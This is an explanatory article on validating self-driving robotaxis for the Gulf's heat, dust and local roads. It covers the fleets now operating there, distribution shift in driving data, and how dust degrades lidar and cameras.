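# Validating self-driving vehicles for Gulf sandstorms, extreme heat and unfamiliar roads

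## What is being validated, and where it already drives

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) sense the surroundings, software works out what the vehicle should do next, and actuators steer and brake. Taxis with such a system and nobody in the driver's seat have carried the public in Phoenix, Arizona, since 2020, and service later began in other American cities and in Chinese cities. They have also carried passengers in the Gulf since November 2025, first in Abu Dhabi and then in Dubai, both in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

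Validating a self-driving vehicle means gathering evidence that it is safe enough for where and how its operator intends to use it. This is harder in the Gulf, where summer air temperatures approach 50°C and windblown dust can be so thick that a driver cannot see the end of the street. Gulf roads and road users also differ from those in most of the data that developers have collected.

### From the sensors to the brakes

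Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 60 km/h along a street in Dubai when a man steps off the kerb 50 metres ahead. (The numbers in this example are illustrative.) The car first senses him. Some of the lidar's pulses bounce off him and return as a few dozen points in a cloud of many thousands, the cameras record him as a patch of pixels, and the radar picks up a weak echo that gives his distance and speed. The RT6, which the Chinese company Baidu uses in Dubai, has more than 30 sensors, according to WAM's *Uber launches Baidu's fully driverless Apollo Go in Dubai* (2026).

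Perception turns those signals into objects, such as a pedestrian 50 metres away walking left. Localisation works out where the car is, usually by matching lidar and camera data against a stored map accurate to a few centimetres, so the system can tell that the pedestrian is in the car's lane and not on the pavement. In WAM's *RTA launches commercial operations involving autonomous taxis* (2026), Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority (RTA) lists such high-definition maps among the components of the city's robotaxis. Prediction then estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, giving a probability to each outcome, such as carrying on, stopping or turning back. Planning chooses a path and speed that stay safe across the likely outcomes, and control converts the plan into brake pressure and a steering angle, correcting both many times a second.

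If the chain takes half a second to produce braking, the car covers about 8 metres in that time and has 42 left. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of 3.3 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. If perception misses the man until he is 25 metres away, the same half-second leaves 17 metres, and the car must brake at 8.3 m/s², close to the most that tyres can deliver on dry asphalt. The planner and the brakes work exactly as before, but the late detection requires braking that the car can barely achieve. A crash attributed to late braking may therefore have been caused by a dirty lens.

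Developers train some of these stages on data and design others by hand. Perception is the clearest example of a trained stage. Engineers give a neural network a very large number of labelled examples and adjust its internal weights until its outputs match the labels, so nobody has to write down what a pedestrian looks like. Developers now largely train prediction as well, and they are moving towards training planning. *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (Pony AI Inc., 2026) describes to investors a driving model that learns basic skills in a first round of training. It is then trained in simulated traffic by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour led to good outcomes. Some developers merge most of these stages into a single network.

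Engineers still design the cooling, the sensor housings, the geometry of localisation, the control laws, and the rules for stopping when something breaks. This matters for validation because designed parts and trained networks fail in different ways. Gaps in the training data can make a network fail, and nobody can find those gaps by reading the network. Designed parts can fail because of their designers' assumptions, for instance about air temperature, but these are usually written in a specification that others can check.

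### Level 4 and the conditions attached to it

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to who does the driving. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver constantly watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 4, the system does all the driving and handles its own failures without relying on anyone in the car to take over, but only under stated conditions. A Level 5 system would do the same without those conditions. The levels don't measure how well a system drives. A vehicle can count as Level 4 by design even if it carries a safety driver during testing.

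The stated conditions make up the operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, speeds and times of day in which the system is meant to drive. An entry might read "urban roads with limits up to 80 km/h, day or night, visibility above 500 metres" (illustrative figures). Passengers see only the map in the app and can easily mistake it for the whole domain. Saudi Arabia's new rules for driverless passenger transport distinguish the geographical area from the operational design domain and regulate both, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تنظم نقل الركاب بالمركبات ذاتية القيادة.. 5 سيارات حداً أدنى* (2026).

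In the Gulf, the domain's weather limits deserve more attention than its map, because dust can put a street outside the domain within an hour. The statements WAM carried for the March launch in Dubai and the August one name the districts served but give no limits for visibility, wind or temperature.

When the vehicle cannot continue safely, because a sensor has failed or the weather has taken it outside its domain, a Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state, at the roadside if possible. Some risk can remain, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may be hit from behind.

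Validation differs from training and verification. In training, engineers feed the system data and adjust it until its errors shrink. Verification compares a component with its specification, as when a supplier confirms that a lidar detects a dark target at 150 metres and keeps working at 85°C (again, illustrative figures). Validation assesses the complete vehicle in its intended use. A vehicle can fail validation even if every component passes verification, perhaps because nobody included airborne dust in the lidar's specification, or because heat that the lidar tolerates slows down the computer that processes its data. Validation evidence must also come from situations that the engineers kept out of training. Otherwise, a good result may show only that the network was trained on the test situations.

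### The Gulf climate

Weather stations measure air temperature in the shade. In July and August, the average daily maximum is about 41°C at Dubai's airport and two or three degrees higher in Riyadh, far inland. The World Meteorological Organization accepts 53.9°C, measured at Mitribah in Kuwait in July 2016, as the highest temperature on record for Asia.

Press figures for individual hot days need more care. Aerospace America gave 52.1°C for the UAE in May 2025 and called it both record-breaking and the second-hottest reading in the country's history, without naming a station. Lu's *From China to the Gulf* says summer temperatures in Abu Dhabi often exceed 40°C and can top 50°C, which is less precise but agrees better with the long-term averages.

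Summer humidity differs between the Gulf coast and the interior. The Gulf is shallow, its surface warms past 30°C in summer, and the moist air above it keeps Dubai and Abu Dhabi humid through the night. Riyadh is very dry in July. A fleet that has driven through a summer only in Riyadh therefore has no experience of the coast's humid heat, or vice versa.

Much of the dust comes with the shamal, a north-westerly wind that blows down the plain of the Tigris and Euphrates and along the Gulf. It is most persistent in June and July, and returns in winter in shorter bursts behind cold fronts. The wind lifts fine sediment in Iraq and can carry it for hundreds of kilometres, so the dust over a city may not come from the nearby desert. Cary Grant, a former US Air Force pilot who flew transports in the region in the 1990s, told Aerospace America that the particles in Saudi Arabia were "almost like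 flour" and got into seals and crevices. Dust storms are made of fine particles like these, which stay suspended in the air, while sandstorms are made of coarser grains that move mostly near the ground.

Meteorologists grade these events by visibility, the greatest distance at which an observer can see a dark object against the horizon. Raised dust that cuts visibility below 1 km counts as a dust storm. Fog has the same threshold, so a count of days below 1 km includes both, and on the UAE coast many of those days are due to winter fog. The count also varies by station, and Kuwait, close to the Iraqi source areas, has many more dust storms than Dubai. A day counts even if the thick dust lasts only half an hour. A developer therefore can't use one count of days for the whole Gulf to estimate how often its vehicles will meet dust. It needs the hourly record from the station nearest the service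 area, with the cause of each drop in visibility.

### Who drives there now

By mid-November 2026 two Chinese developers, Baidu's robotaxi business Apollo Go and Guangzhou-based WeRide, were running paid taxis in Dubai with nobody at the wheel. Both started commercial service at the end of March in the neighbouring coastal districts of Jumeirah and Umm Suqeim. WeRide (2026) reports that it began a supervised trial in Dubai in December 2025, received a permit for driverless trials in February and started fare-paying driverless rides on 31 March. Apollo Go's rides were free at first and had become a paid option by August, according to Khaleej Times' *Uber launches Baidu's driverless Apollo Go taxis in Dubai; how to book* (2026). On 20 August its cars also joined the app of Uber, the American ride-hailing company, which supplies the customers while its partners provide the driving system.

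The service has run through one summer. Xia (2026), in *Letter from Mideast*, describes an uneventful Apollo Go ride along the Jumeirah coast on a "sweltering" afternoon. One ride cannot establish how well the service performs, but it shows that the service was carrying passengers in the season that worries engineers most.

The service remains small, and its published fleet and trip counts are hard to reconcile. The RTA announced 100 vehicles in March. In August, Khaleej Times' *Dubai robotaxis travel four million kilometres; customer satisfaction at 97%* (2026) reported a fleet of 144, with 48 in active operation. Two months later, an RTA official gave a figure of about 90 in Al Bayan's *11 ألف رحلة للمركبات ذاتية القيادة في دبي خلال 196 يوماً* (2026), up from 10 when the first phase began. Some of these totals may include test cars. The same official counted more than 11,000 trips in 196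 days, an average of just under 400 a week. He also gave a figure of nearly 780 trips a week, about twice that average, which may describe only recent weeks.

Driverless taxis serve only parts of Dubai. When Uber expands to Downtown Dubai, Business Bay and the financial centre, each vehicle will at first carry a specialist to monitor it, and driverless service will follow if the regulator approves, according to Khaleej Times' *Uber driverless taxi services to expand to Downtown Dubai, DIFC, Business Bay* (2026). The same article reports that passengers in Jumeirah and Umm Suqeim will be able to travel door to door instead of between fixed stops. Uber wants to complete the expansion by the end of 2027, according to Gulf News' *Uber bets Dh184 million on robotaxis in Dubai*.

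Driverless service began earlier in Abu Dhabi, where WeRide launched Level 4 rides without a driver in November 2025, again through Uber. Lu notes that no other city outside the United States had driverless cars on Uber's platform at the time. In October 2026, WeRide (2026) still listed Abu Dhabi as one of its driverless commercial markets, along with Dubai, Beijing and Guangzhou. Apollo Go works with Autogo in Abu Dhabi. S&P Global Mobility reported in July 2025 that the two companies had begun initial trials and aimed to have the city's largest fully driverless fleet by 2026. That report is more than a year old and is evidence only of the trials and the target.

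Tesla's road trials in Abu Dhabi are in a different category because their safety depends partly on a human driver, as at Level 2. The emirate's Integrated Transport Centre opened the trials of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in February 2026, and WAM (2026) reports that they take place under driver supervision. Good results would therefore provide little evidence of how the car performs without a driver to correct it.

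Pony.ai, the third large Chinese developer, is further along in Doha than in Dubai. In September 2026 it and the state transport company Mowasalat launched a robotaxi experience programme in Doha that Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Achieves Phased Progress in Doha Robotaxi Commercial Operations* (2026) calls the city's first fully driverless one. Xia reported in late September that Pony.ai planned a commercial launch in Dubai before the end of the year. The passage on overseas robotaxis in Pony AI Inc.'s results of 18 November names Zagreb, London, Manchester and Kazakhstan, but no Gulf city.

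WeRide began robotaxi trials in Riyadh in May 2025 and expected full commercial service by the end of that year, according to S&P Global Mobility. WeRide did not include Riyadh among the driverless markets it named in October 2026, which suggests that the schedule slipped, though it did not present the list as complete. Level 4 vehicles deliver parcels in the city's Al-Falah district, as Okaz's *تدشّين أول مركبة توصيل ذاتية القيادة في الرياض* reported, but they carry no passengers. The November 2026 rules allow a passenger vehicle to run without a safety officer on board once the transport authority agrees, according to Okaz's *5 مركبات شرط للترخيص.. السماح بنقل الركاب بسيارات ذاتية القيادة دون سائق*.

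### Where the experience comes from

The self-driving cars coming to the Gulf are mostly Chinese, though discussions of this subject tend to start from cars developed in Silicon Valley. S&P Global Mobility observed in 2025 that Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai were all moving into the region, while Waymo, the leading American operator, had not targeted it. The Chinese companies' driving experience comes overwhelmingly from elsewhere. WAM reported that Baidu's Apollo Go claimed over 350 million autonomous kilometres across 28 cities when it joined Uber in Dubai. By then, the RTA had counted 4 million kilometres for all robotaxis in the emirate. Even if Apollo Go had driven all of them, they would make up little more than 1 per cent of its total. Chen Qiang, who runs Baidu's self-driving business in the UAE, told Xia that Chinese firms had been optimising their systems for the country's climate and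 roads. The article gives no details of what they changed or how they tested it.

American driving data include extreme heat and dust as well as Silicon Valley's mild weather. Waymo has driven for years in Phoenix, where the average July maximum is about 41°C and summer storms bring walls of dust. Chinese data vary just as much. Beijing gets dust from the Gobi in spring, when the air is still cool, and Guangzhou has long, humid summers with hardly any dust.

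## Why driving data from one region may not hold in another

Engineers call it a distribution shift when a system drives in conditions that differ from those in which its developers trained or tested it. A shift may be harmless, but if it causes harm, the remedy depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

Sometimes conditions the developer already knows are more common in the new region. A car that moves from Phoenix to Kuwait may handle each hour of dust as well as before, yet fail more often because it spends more hours in dust.

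Camera images can also look different. Windblown sand covers kerbs and lane markings, camels stand beside desert highways, and many pedestrians wear a long white kandura or black abaya that hides the movement of their legs. The car should still keep to its lane and give way to pedestrians, but a network trained without such images may not recognise what is in them.

The most awkward case is a familiar input that calls for a different action. A British or American driver who flashes the headlights at a junction is often letting someone else go first. In the Gulf, the flash more often means that the driver is coming through, so a car that relied on the British or American meaning might pull out. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports a simulation in which a driving policy trained on Singapore's left-hand traffic kept left in Boston, and two cars met head-on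 after 3.6 seconds. The Gulf states, China and the United States all drive on the right, so Chinese and American robotaxis avoid this error in the Gulf.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, worked out how to measure what each kind contributes to a drop in performance. They train a classifier to guess whether an example comes from the source region or the target region. Examples that it cannot place with confidence are common to both regions, and these get the most weight in a shared set. The total drop is then the sum of three differences:

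- the error on shared inputs minus the error on all source inputs, using the source region's correct answers both times. This is large when hard but known cases have become more common.
- the error on shared inputs with the target region's correct answers minus the error on the same inputs with the source region's. This is large when the same input calls for a different answer.
- the error on all target inputs minus the error on shared inputs, using the target region's answers both times. This is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

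One worked example uses census data to predict whether a person has a job. A model trained on data from West Virginia was right 70 per cent of the time on that data and 61 per cent of the time in Maryland. If Maryland only has more of the kinds of people whose employment was already hard to predict, giving them more weight in training may be enough. If similar people have different chances of employment in the two states, the modellers need new labels or an additional input. If Maryland has kinds of people who barely appear in the West Virginia data, someone has to survey them.

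A robotaxi developer has similar choices. It can give its existing dust recordings more weight, relabel headlight flashes for the Gulf, or collect new footage of camels. Cai and colleagues concede, though, that the split between hard but known inputs and rare ones is partly arbitrary. Dust that appears in one kilometre in ten thousand could count as either. Average performance can also hide a severe drop in one subgroup, so *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a search for subgroups, above a chosen minimum size, in which performance falls by more than a chosen amount. In a taxi fleet, one such subgroup might be night trips in dust.

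### Reweighting the driving record

If the target region differs only in how often each driving condition occurs, a developer can estimate the failure rate there from its old record. That rate is R = Σ q(c) × r(c), where q(c) is the share of the target region's driving done in condition c and r(c) is the failure rate in that condition.

The table applies this to a system that fails once per million kilometres in clear air and 200 times per million in dust. All numbers in the table are illustrative.

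| | Failures per million km | Share of source driving | Share of Gulf driving | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1 | 99.99% | 99% | 0.99 |
| Dust | 200 | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Average failures per million km | | 1.02 | 2.99 | |

The average failure rate almost triples in the Gulf, although the system performs exactly as well in each condition as it did in the source region. Dust causes about 2 per cent of failures in the source region, so an engineer there could reasonably work on something else first, but it causes two-thirds of failures in the Gulf.

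The last column gives the importance weight, which is a condition's frequency in the target region divided by its frequency in the source region. Each source kilometre driven in that condition must count this many times for the record to resemble Gulf driving. Suppose the record contains 100 million kilometres, of which only 10,000 are in dust. At the assumed rate, those 10,000 kilometres produce two failures on average. Each failure counts a hundred times, so the Gulf estimate depends heavily on a couple of events. There is about a one-in-seven chance that the record contains no dust failures, in which case the Gulf estimate would be 0.99, slightly better than the true rate in the source region.

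The method also works only if a kilometre of dust is equally dangerous in both places. It may not be if "dust" means a ten-minute wall of it in Arizona and a day of fine haze in Kuwait, or if other drivers react to it differently. Dividing dust into finer categories helps with the first problem but leaves fewer kilometres of data in each.

If the source data never contain a condition, its weight is undefined, because the calculation divides by zero. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the reweighted estimate is then always too low. The true risk is the sum of the risk from conditions the source data cover and the risk from conditions they don't. With perfect weights, reweighting recovers the first part exactly but leaves out the second, which is always positive under their assumptions. If the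 source record in the example had contained no dust, reweighting would have given 0.99 failures per million kilometres, against a true rate of 2.99.

Fang and colleagues propose splitting a small sample of target data in two. The part that resembles the training data is used to set the weights, and the rest is added directly to the training data. This method requires some local data. They also warn that the usual statistical tests can detect that two distributions differ, but not whether one includes situations that the other lacks. A developer may therefore not know that a condition is missing.

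Insurers face the same problem when a robotaxi company enters a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, models 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four American metropolitan areas, three of which account for more than 90 per cent of the miles. The model combines each city's own record with the pooled record of all four, giving the city's own record a weight of 0.12 to 0.46. It can also give more weight to cities that resemble the new one in road layout, land use and past crashes, but Jang calculates that the benefit of doing so would be detectable only with around twelve cities. The model's weather variable is the share of operating hours in rain or fog. It has no term for dust, so even a good forecast for Miami or Denver, two of the cities Jang tries, would not justify one for Riyadh.

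### Testing detectors away from home

Researchers have measured the problem by training a detector on data from one place and testing it on data from another. They usually score the detector by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more of the objects present and reports fewer that aren't there.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran the classic experiment in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*. They trained lidar-based car detectors on five datasets, one from Karlsruhe in Germany and the others wholly or partly from American cities, and tested each detector on all five. A detection counted only if the predicted and true boxes overlapped by more than 70 per cent of their combined volume. On nearby, unobstructed cars in Waymo's data from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco, the detector trained on that data scored 85.3 and the one trained on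 Karlsruhe data scored 11.9. The gap was smaller but still large for a detector trained on data from Palo Alto, in Silicon Valley, which scored 39.4 in Karlsruhe, against 82.5 for one trained locally.

Despite these low scores, the detectors had found most of the cars. They got the sizes wrong because they had learned them from the region where they were trained, and American cars are bigger. When Wang and colleagues gave the Karlsruhe detector's boxes the correct dimensions, its score on Waymo's data rose from 11.9 to 77.1. This correction identified the problem but can't be used in practice because it requires the true dimensions. Two practical remedies also worked well. Resizing the cars in the German training data to match American averages raised the score to 53.3, and retraining briefly on ten labelled local scenes raised it to 70.9. A developer preparing for the Gulf, where large SUVs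 and pickups are common, could get the average sizes from vehicle registrations.

The five datasets were also recorded with different sensors, so location alone doesn't explain the drop. *Unified Domain Generalization and Adaptation for Multi-View 3D Object Detection* (2024) reports that changing only where the cameras sit on the vehicle can cut a detector's score by up to 67 per cent. *AutoExpert* (2025) describes a severe drop between two lidar datasets and attributes it to the sensors. In *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026), transfer between Waymo's data and nuScenes, which covers Boston and Singapore, worked much better than transfer to or from the Karlsruhe set.

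*CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the city, because it uses nuScenes data, which was collected with the same sensor layout in Boston and Singapore. A camera-based detector tested in Boston scored 16.45 when trained on both cities and 10.18 when trained only on Singapore, a drop of almost two-fifths. A separate network that labels the scene as seen from above fell from 76.0 to 43.5 on its own measure. However, Singapore supplies only 12,435 of the 28,130 training samples, so the Singapore-only models also had less than half the data.

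The quantity of data probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because looking like Boston also mattered. Qian and colleagues generated artificial images that kept Singapore's road geometry but had Boston's appearance, and pretraining on these raised the detection score to 13.06. When they described Singapore's appearance to the generator instead, the score reached only 11.24.

A self-driving system's performance can fall even between locations in the same city. *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025) tested lidar detectors at three intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany, and found a drop of 14 points at intersections absent from training. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) shows one way that testing on familiar streets can overstate performance. At a wide Boston crossing without lane markings, two driving models followed the single path that earlier cars had taken there. After retraining without data from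 the test locations, one turned right, off the drivable area, and the other drifted left. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that a planner trained in Boston collided more often in Singapore.

If a fleet will only ever serve Jumeirah, testing it on Jumeirah's streets is fair even if the training data include those streets. But the same test is weak evidence of how the fleet would perform in Downtown Dubai, where Uber wants to expand next.

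Models trained on Chinese data have been tested in other regions less often than those trained on American or European data. *BMD-45* (2026) includes one such test, using footage from roadside CCTV rather than cameras on vehicles. A detector trained on UA-DETRAC, a Chinese traffic dataset, scored 33.6 on footage from a developing city, while the same detector trained on local footage scored 83.8. UA-DETRAC has 1.2 million labelled boxes but only about 8,200 different vehicles, so lack of variety may explain much of the gap. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) trains models only on Chinese driving and tests them on driving from Europe, Japan and Korea, the United States and a group of other countries. This design would suit the Gulf's fleets.

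None of these experiments reports a separate score for Gulf streets. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), built to test regional driving knowledge, covers China, Japan, Singapore, Britain, India and the United States. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) surveyed 78 street-scene datasets and found that those naming their countries covered an average of 1.8 countries each. The companies have published no figure either, so outsiders do not know how much performance drops between Guangzhou and Dubai, or between Phoenix and Riyadh.

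### The case for transfer

Much of driving is the same everywhere, and in some ways the Gulf is an easy place to bring a self-driving car developed elsewhere. Srinivas Peeta, who directs an automated transport laboratory at Georgia Tech, told Combs in *Why the UAE and Saudi Arabia are in the fast lane* that the two countries suit self-driving cars well if their roads are robust and their signs clear. He had reservations about dust storms and local habits such as lane discipline.

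Broad pretraining is a reason for optimism, because a network that has learned from images of many countries depends less on the peculiarities of any one of them. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a system built on the chip company Qualcomm's own data from more than 60 countries missed 0.49 per cent of signs in over 221,000 test sequences. This shows that one system can serve many countries, but entering a country absent from the data is harder. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests this harder case by withholding whole regions, including Iran and Turkey. It finds that an adapted version of CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images, improves transfer to them.

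The meanings of signs also carry over well from one country to another. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) looked for equivalents of 34 signs in other countries and found an average match of 92 per cent among parties to the Vienna Convention, the treaty that standardises road signs. Gulf signs largely follow the same pattern of shapes and colours.

A little local data may fill the gaps that pretraining leaves. *Spot-the-Camel* (2023) adapted detectors pretrained on everyday photographs to find camels, using a limited number of examples. Pretraining thus covers signs, ordinary vehicles, pedestrians in unfamiliar clothes and, with some local data, animals. It helps much less with local driving habits, because a photograph of a headlight flash doesn't show what the driver meant by it.

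Fleets that drive in many cities have a different advantage, because each new city adds conditions to the source data and makes importance weights usable where they were previously undefined. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) found that training on British and American roads together gave the best results in each country, so adding variety need not reduce accuracy at home. In *TerraZero* (2026), a simulated driving policy trained only on right-hand-traffic maps scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. This was practically the same as the 0.748 scored by a policy whose training included Singapore. The first policy had apparently learned to follow lanes on either side of the road.

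Waymo made a case based on multi-city testing in a post published when its commercial service was still centred on Phoenix. It had tested in 25 cities, including foggy San Francisco and snowy Novi, Michigan, and it named Arizona's heat and dust storms among the conditions it was designing for. The post gives no failure rates for any of these conditions. WeRide can make a similar case with Guangzhou's humid heat and Beijing's spring dust.

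This argument is strongest for heat. A computer at a given temperature and load behaves the same way in Guangzhou as in Dubai, so results from tests on identical hardware apply in the Gulf if the tests reach Gulf temperatures. The argument is weaker for combinations of conditions. A fleet may have driven in humid heat in one city and dust in another, but never through dust in 45°C air, so the weight for that combination is still undefined.

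Appearance matters less for sensors that measure geometry directly. A lidar can measure the distance to a wall of red brick or sand-coloured concrete, and it doesn't depend on daylight. *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2026) found that lidar detectors were less sensitive than camera detectors to a change of viewpoint, though it tested this on generated data. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues recorded new streets with a 128-beam lidar and judged the difference between their scans and the older Karlsruhe scans to be minimal, especially near the vehicle.

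Lidar detectors learn patterns specific to their own sensor's beams, and *GBlobs* (2025) blames this for poor results across datasets. This matters little for an operator that uses the same car and sensors in every city. Unfamiliar objects are a bigger problem. When Nekrasov and colleagues placed objects that were missing from the training data on the road, their models tended to label them as something known, with high confidence. A lidar may therefore measure the distance to a camel correctly while the software misidentifies it. That could be enough for the car to brake, but not to predict where the animal will go.

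Lidar geometry helps with pale streets, strong sunlight and unfamiliar buildings. It is unreliable in thick dust because the particles reflect some of the laser light back to the sensor and block part of the rest.

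## What airborne dust does to cameras, lidar and radar

Dust degrades cameras and lidar at the same time because both depend on light. Radar waves are thousands of times longer than light waves and pass through dust almost unaffected, but radar gives a much coarser picture of the road.

### How far light gets through dust

A grain of dust in the path of a ray absorbs the light or scatters it in another direction. The extinction coefficient measures how much light each metre of air removes in these two ways. Engineers can estimate it from visibility, which weather stations already report. A dark object's contrast against the horizon falls exponentially with distance, and a human observer loses sight of the object when about 2 per cent of the contrast is left. So exp(−coefficient × visibility) = 0.02, which gives:

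extinction coefficient = 3.912 / visibility

At a visibility of 200 metres, the coefficient is about 0.0196 per metre.

Light from a pedestrian crosses the dust once on its way to a camera. A lidar pulse has to cross it twice, out and back, so the share of the signal that survives is:

two-way lidar transmission = exp(−2 × coefficient × distance)

When visibility is 200 metres, about 14 per cent of the lidar signal survives at 50 metres and 2 per cent at 100 metres. The table gives results for other visibilities, as a percentage of the contrast or signal in clear air. The visibilities are illustrative, and the calculation assumes uniform dust.

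| Visibility | Camera contrast at 50 m | Camera contrast at 100 m | Lidar signal at 50 m | Lidar signal at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 82% | 68% | 68% | 46% |
| 500 m | 68% | 46% | 46% | 21% |
| 200 m | 38% | 14% | 14% | 2% |
| 100 m | 14% | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |

A lidar's return also weakens with distance in clear air, roughly with the square of the distance if the target is large enough to catch the whole beam. The return from 100 metres is then a quarter as strong as the return from 50 metres. When visibility is 200 metres, it is only about 3.5 per cent as strong as the 50-metre return in the same conditions.

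The formulas assume that dust attenuates visible light and laser light equally. Car lidars usually emit infrared light at 905 or 1,550 nanometres, while human sight is most sensitive near 550. This assumption is reasonable for grains several micrometres across, which are larger than all these wavelengths. But coarser grains fall out first on a long journey from Iraq, and the finest of those that remain scatter infrared light less than visible light. The formulas may therefore overstate the lidar's losses, unless the minerals in the dust absorb strongly at the laser's wavelength.

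Many automatic instruments define visibility using a contrast threshold of 5 per cent instead of 2, which changes the constant from 3.912 to about 3.0. If such an instrument reports 200 metres, 22 per cent of the lidar signal survives at 50 metres and 5 per cent at 100. A developer that sets a weather limit from airport data therefore needs to know how the airport measures visibility.

### Cameras

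Dust reduces the light that reaches a camera from an object such as a pedestrian. It also scatters sunlight into the lens, which adds a bright haze to the image. Desert dust often contains iron minerals that absorb more blue light than red, so the image turns yellow or orange, and white lane markings look much like the sand beside them. At night, the car's headlights light up the nearest dust, as they do in fog, and their light must travel through the dust to the object and back, as a lidar pulse does.

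The 2 per cent contrast threshold describes human eyes. A camera with little electronic noise can record smaller differences, which software can then amplify. But amplification also increases the noise, and a network trained mostly on clear images may not recognise a pedestrian in the result.

Few measurements show how many road users a camera system misses in real dust. Researchers often use DAWN, a dataset of about 1,000 photographs of traffic in fog, snow, rain and sandstorms. Kenk and Hassaballah, who published it in 2020, found the photographs through web searches and drew labelled boxes around the vehicles and people. A detector's score on the sandstorm photographs shows whether it copes with some real scenes, but not how much the dust reduced its performance, because DAWN has no clear-air photographs of the same streets and no record of visibility. The traffic in the sandstorm photographs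 may be farther away or more crowded than in the clear-weather images used for comparison, which could lower the score even without dust.

To measure how badly dust affects these sensors, someone has to record the same scene with and without dust and log the visibility each time. None of the large public driving datasets comes from the Gulf, and the robotaxi operators there have published no detection rates in dust.

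### Missed objects and phantom obstacles

In clear air, each lidar pulse that hits a pedestrian returns as one sharp peak of light. In dust, the receiver may get an earlier peak from the grains and a weaker one from the pedestrian. Depending on the sizes and positions of these peaks, the lidar's electronics may produce a point at the pedestrian's true distance, a point at the dust, a point at a wrong distance because the two peaks were merged, or no point at all.

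Phillips, Guenther and McAree (2017), in *When the Dust Settles*, classified lidar measurements in dust into four behaviours and explained them by the shape of the returning signal. The commercial lidar they tested made systematic errors. When it measured dust, it measured the leading edge of the cloud. A dense cloud can therefore appear in the data as a surface facing the car, like the back of a lorry.

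Phillips and colleagues also found that dust began to affect the lidar's measurements when transmittance, the share of light that gets through, fell below 71 to 74 per cent, though the threshold varied considerably with conditions. The lidar could still measure the distance to a dull target at 6 per cent transmittance, and to a target made of the retroreflective material used on road signs at 2 per cent.

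If these are one-way figures, they correspond to very different distances on the road. In uniform dust with 200 metres of visibility, transmittance falls to 71–74 per cent after 15 to 18 metres, but to 6 per cent only after about 144 metres. This conversion is rough, because the signal also weakens with distance to the target, but it suggests that a lidar can produce both correct and false points over a wide range of distances in the same dust.

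The false points are also fairly predictable. In *A probabilistic model for simulating the effect of airborne dust*, Goodin, Durst and colleagues (2013) tested two types of lidar in the laboratory and outdoors. They found that the probability of a return from the dust correlated strongly (R² above 0.95) with the dust's optical depth, which is the extinction coefficient multiplied by the length of the path through the dust. A developer with similar measurements for its own lidar could estimate how often false points will occur at a given visibility.

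Dust can make a self-driving system fail in two opposite ways. The system may miss a real object, or detect it too late, because too few points remain. It may also mistake the dust for an obstacle and brake hard for no reason, a danger that Hadj-Bachir, de Souza and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles*. This phantom braking is especially dangerous on a fast road, where the driver behind is looking through the same dust. Engineers can reduce phantom braking by requiring more or stronger points before the system registers an object, but this also makes the system more likely to miss a pedestrian.

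### Filtering out the dust

Many lidars can report more than one peak from each pulse, a feature called multi-echo. The user can usually choose the first peak, the strongest or the last. The last is attractive in dust because a solid object stops the pulse, so the object's peak comes after any from dust in front of it.

*Autoware in Construction* (Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting Autoware, an open-source driving system designed mainly for public roads, to construction sites, where wheels, loading and wind all raise dust. On a large dump truck, the dust cloud dominated the lidar data when the team used the strongest peak in the lidar signal. Using the last peak preserved more of the ground and of the objects behind the cloud.

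Dust also tends to reflect less light than solid objects, so software can filter it out by discarding lidar points with low intensity. In one test, a vehicle raised a dense dust cloud in front of traffic cones and a mannequin. Points with an intensity of 1 or lower on the sensor's scale corresponded closely to the dust and the ground behind it, while the cones and mannequin remained bright. Filtering by intensity could therefore remove much of the dust faster than comparing each point with its neighbours.

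Otsuki and colleagues found that different lidar models report intensity on different scales, so each sensor needs its own threshold before the software combines their data. They also found that removing the weak points too early makes it harder to locate the ground, because some of them are real ground. They therefore flag the weak points, estimate the ground with those points still included, and then discard the flagged points above the ground.

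The weak ground points show that this filter risks deleting solid objects. Dust in front of a surface can make the surface's return as weak as a return from dust, and the same could happen to a pedestrian in dark clothes. Otsuki and colleagues' pictures show that the filter can clean up a scene, and the mannequin stayed bright, but they give no detection rates, so their work doesn't show how often the filter would delete a person.

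Filtering also can't restore a peak that the lidar has already thrown away. Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured how often this happens in fog. They parked one to three vehicles 10 to 20 metres from a lidar and used a fog machine to produce a bank of fog in between. Since they had also recorded each scene without fog, they knew where every object's peak should be. They sorted the recordings by how much of the objects' peak intensity survived:

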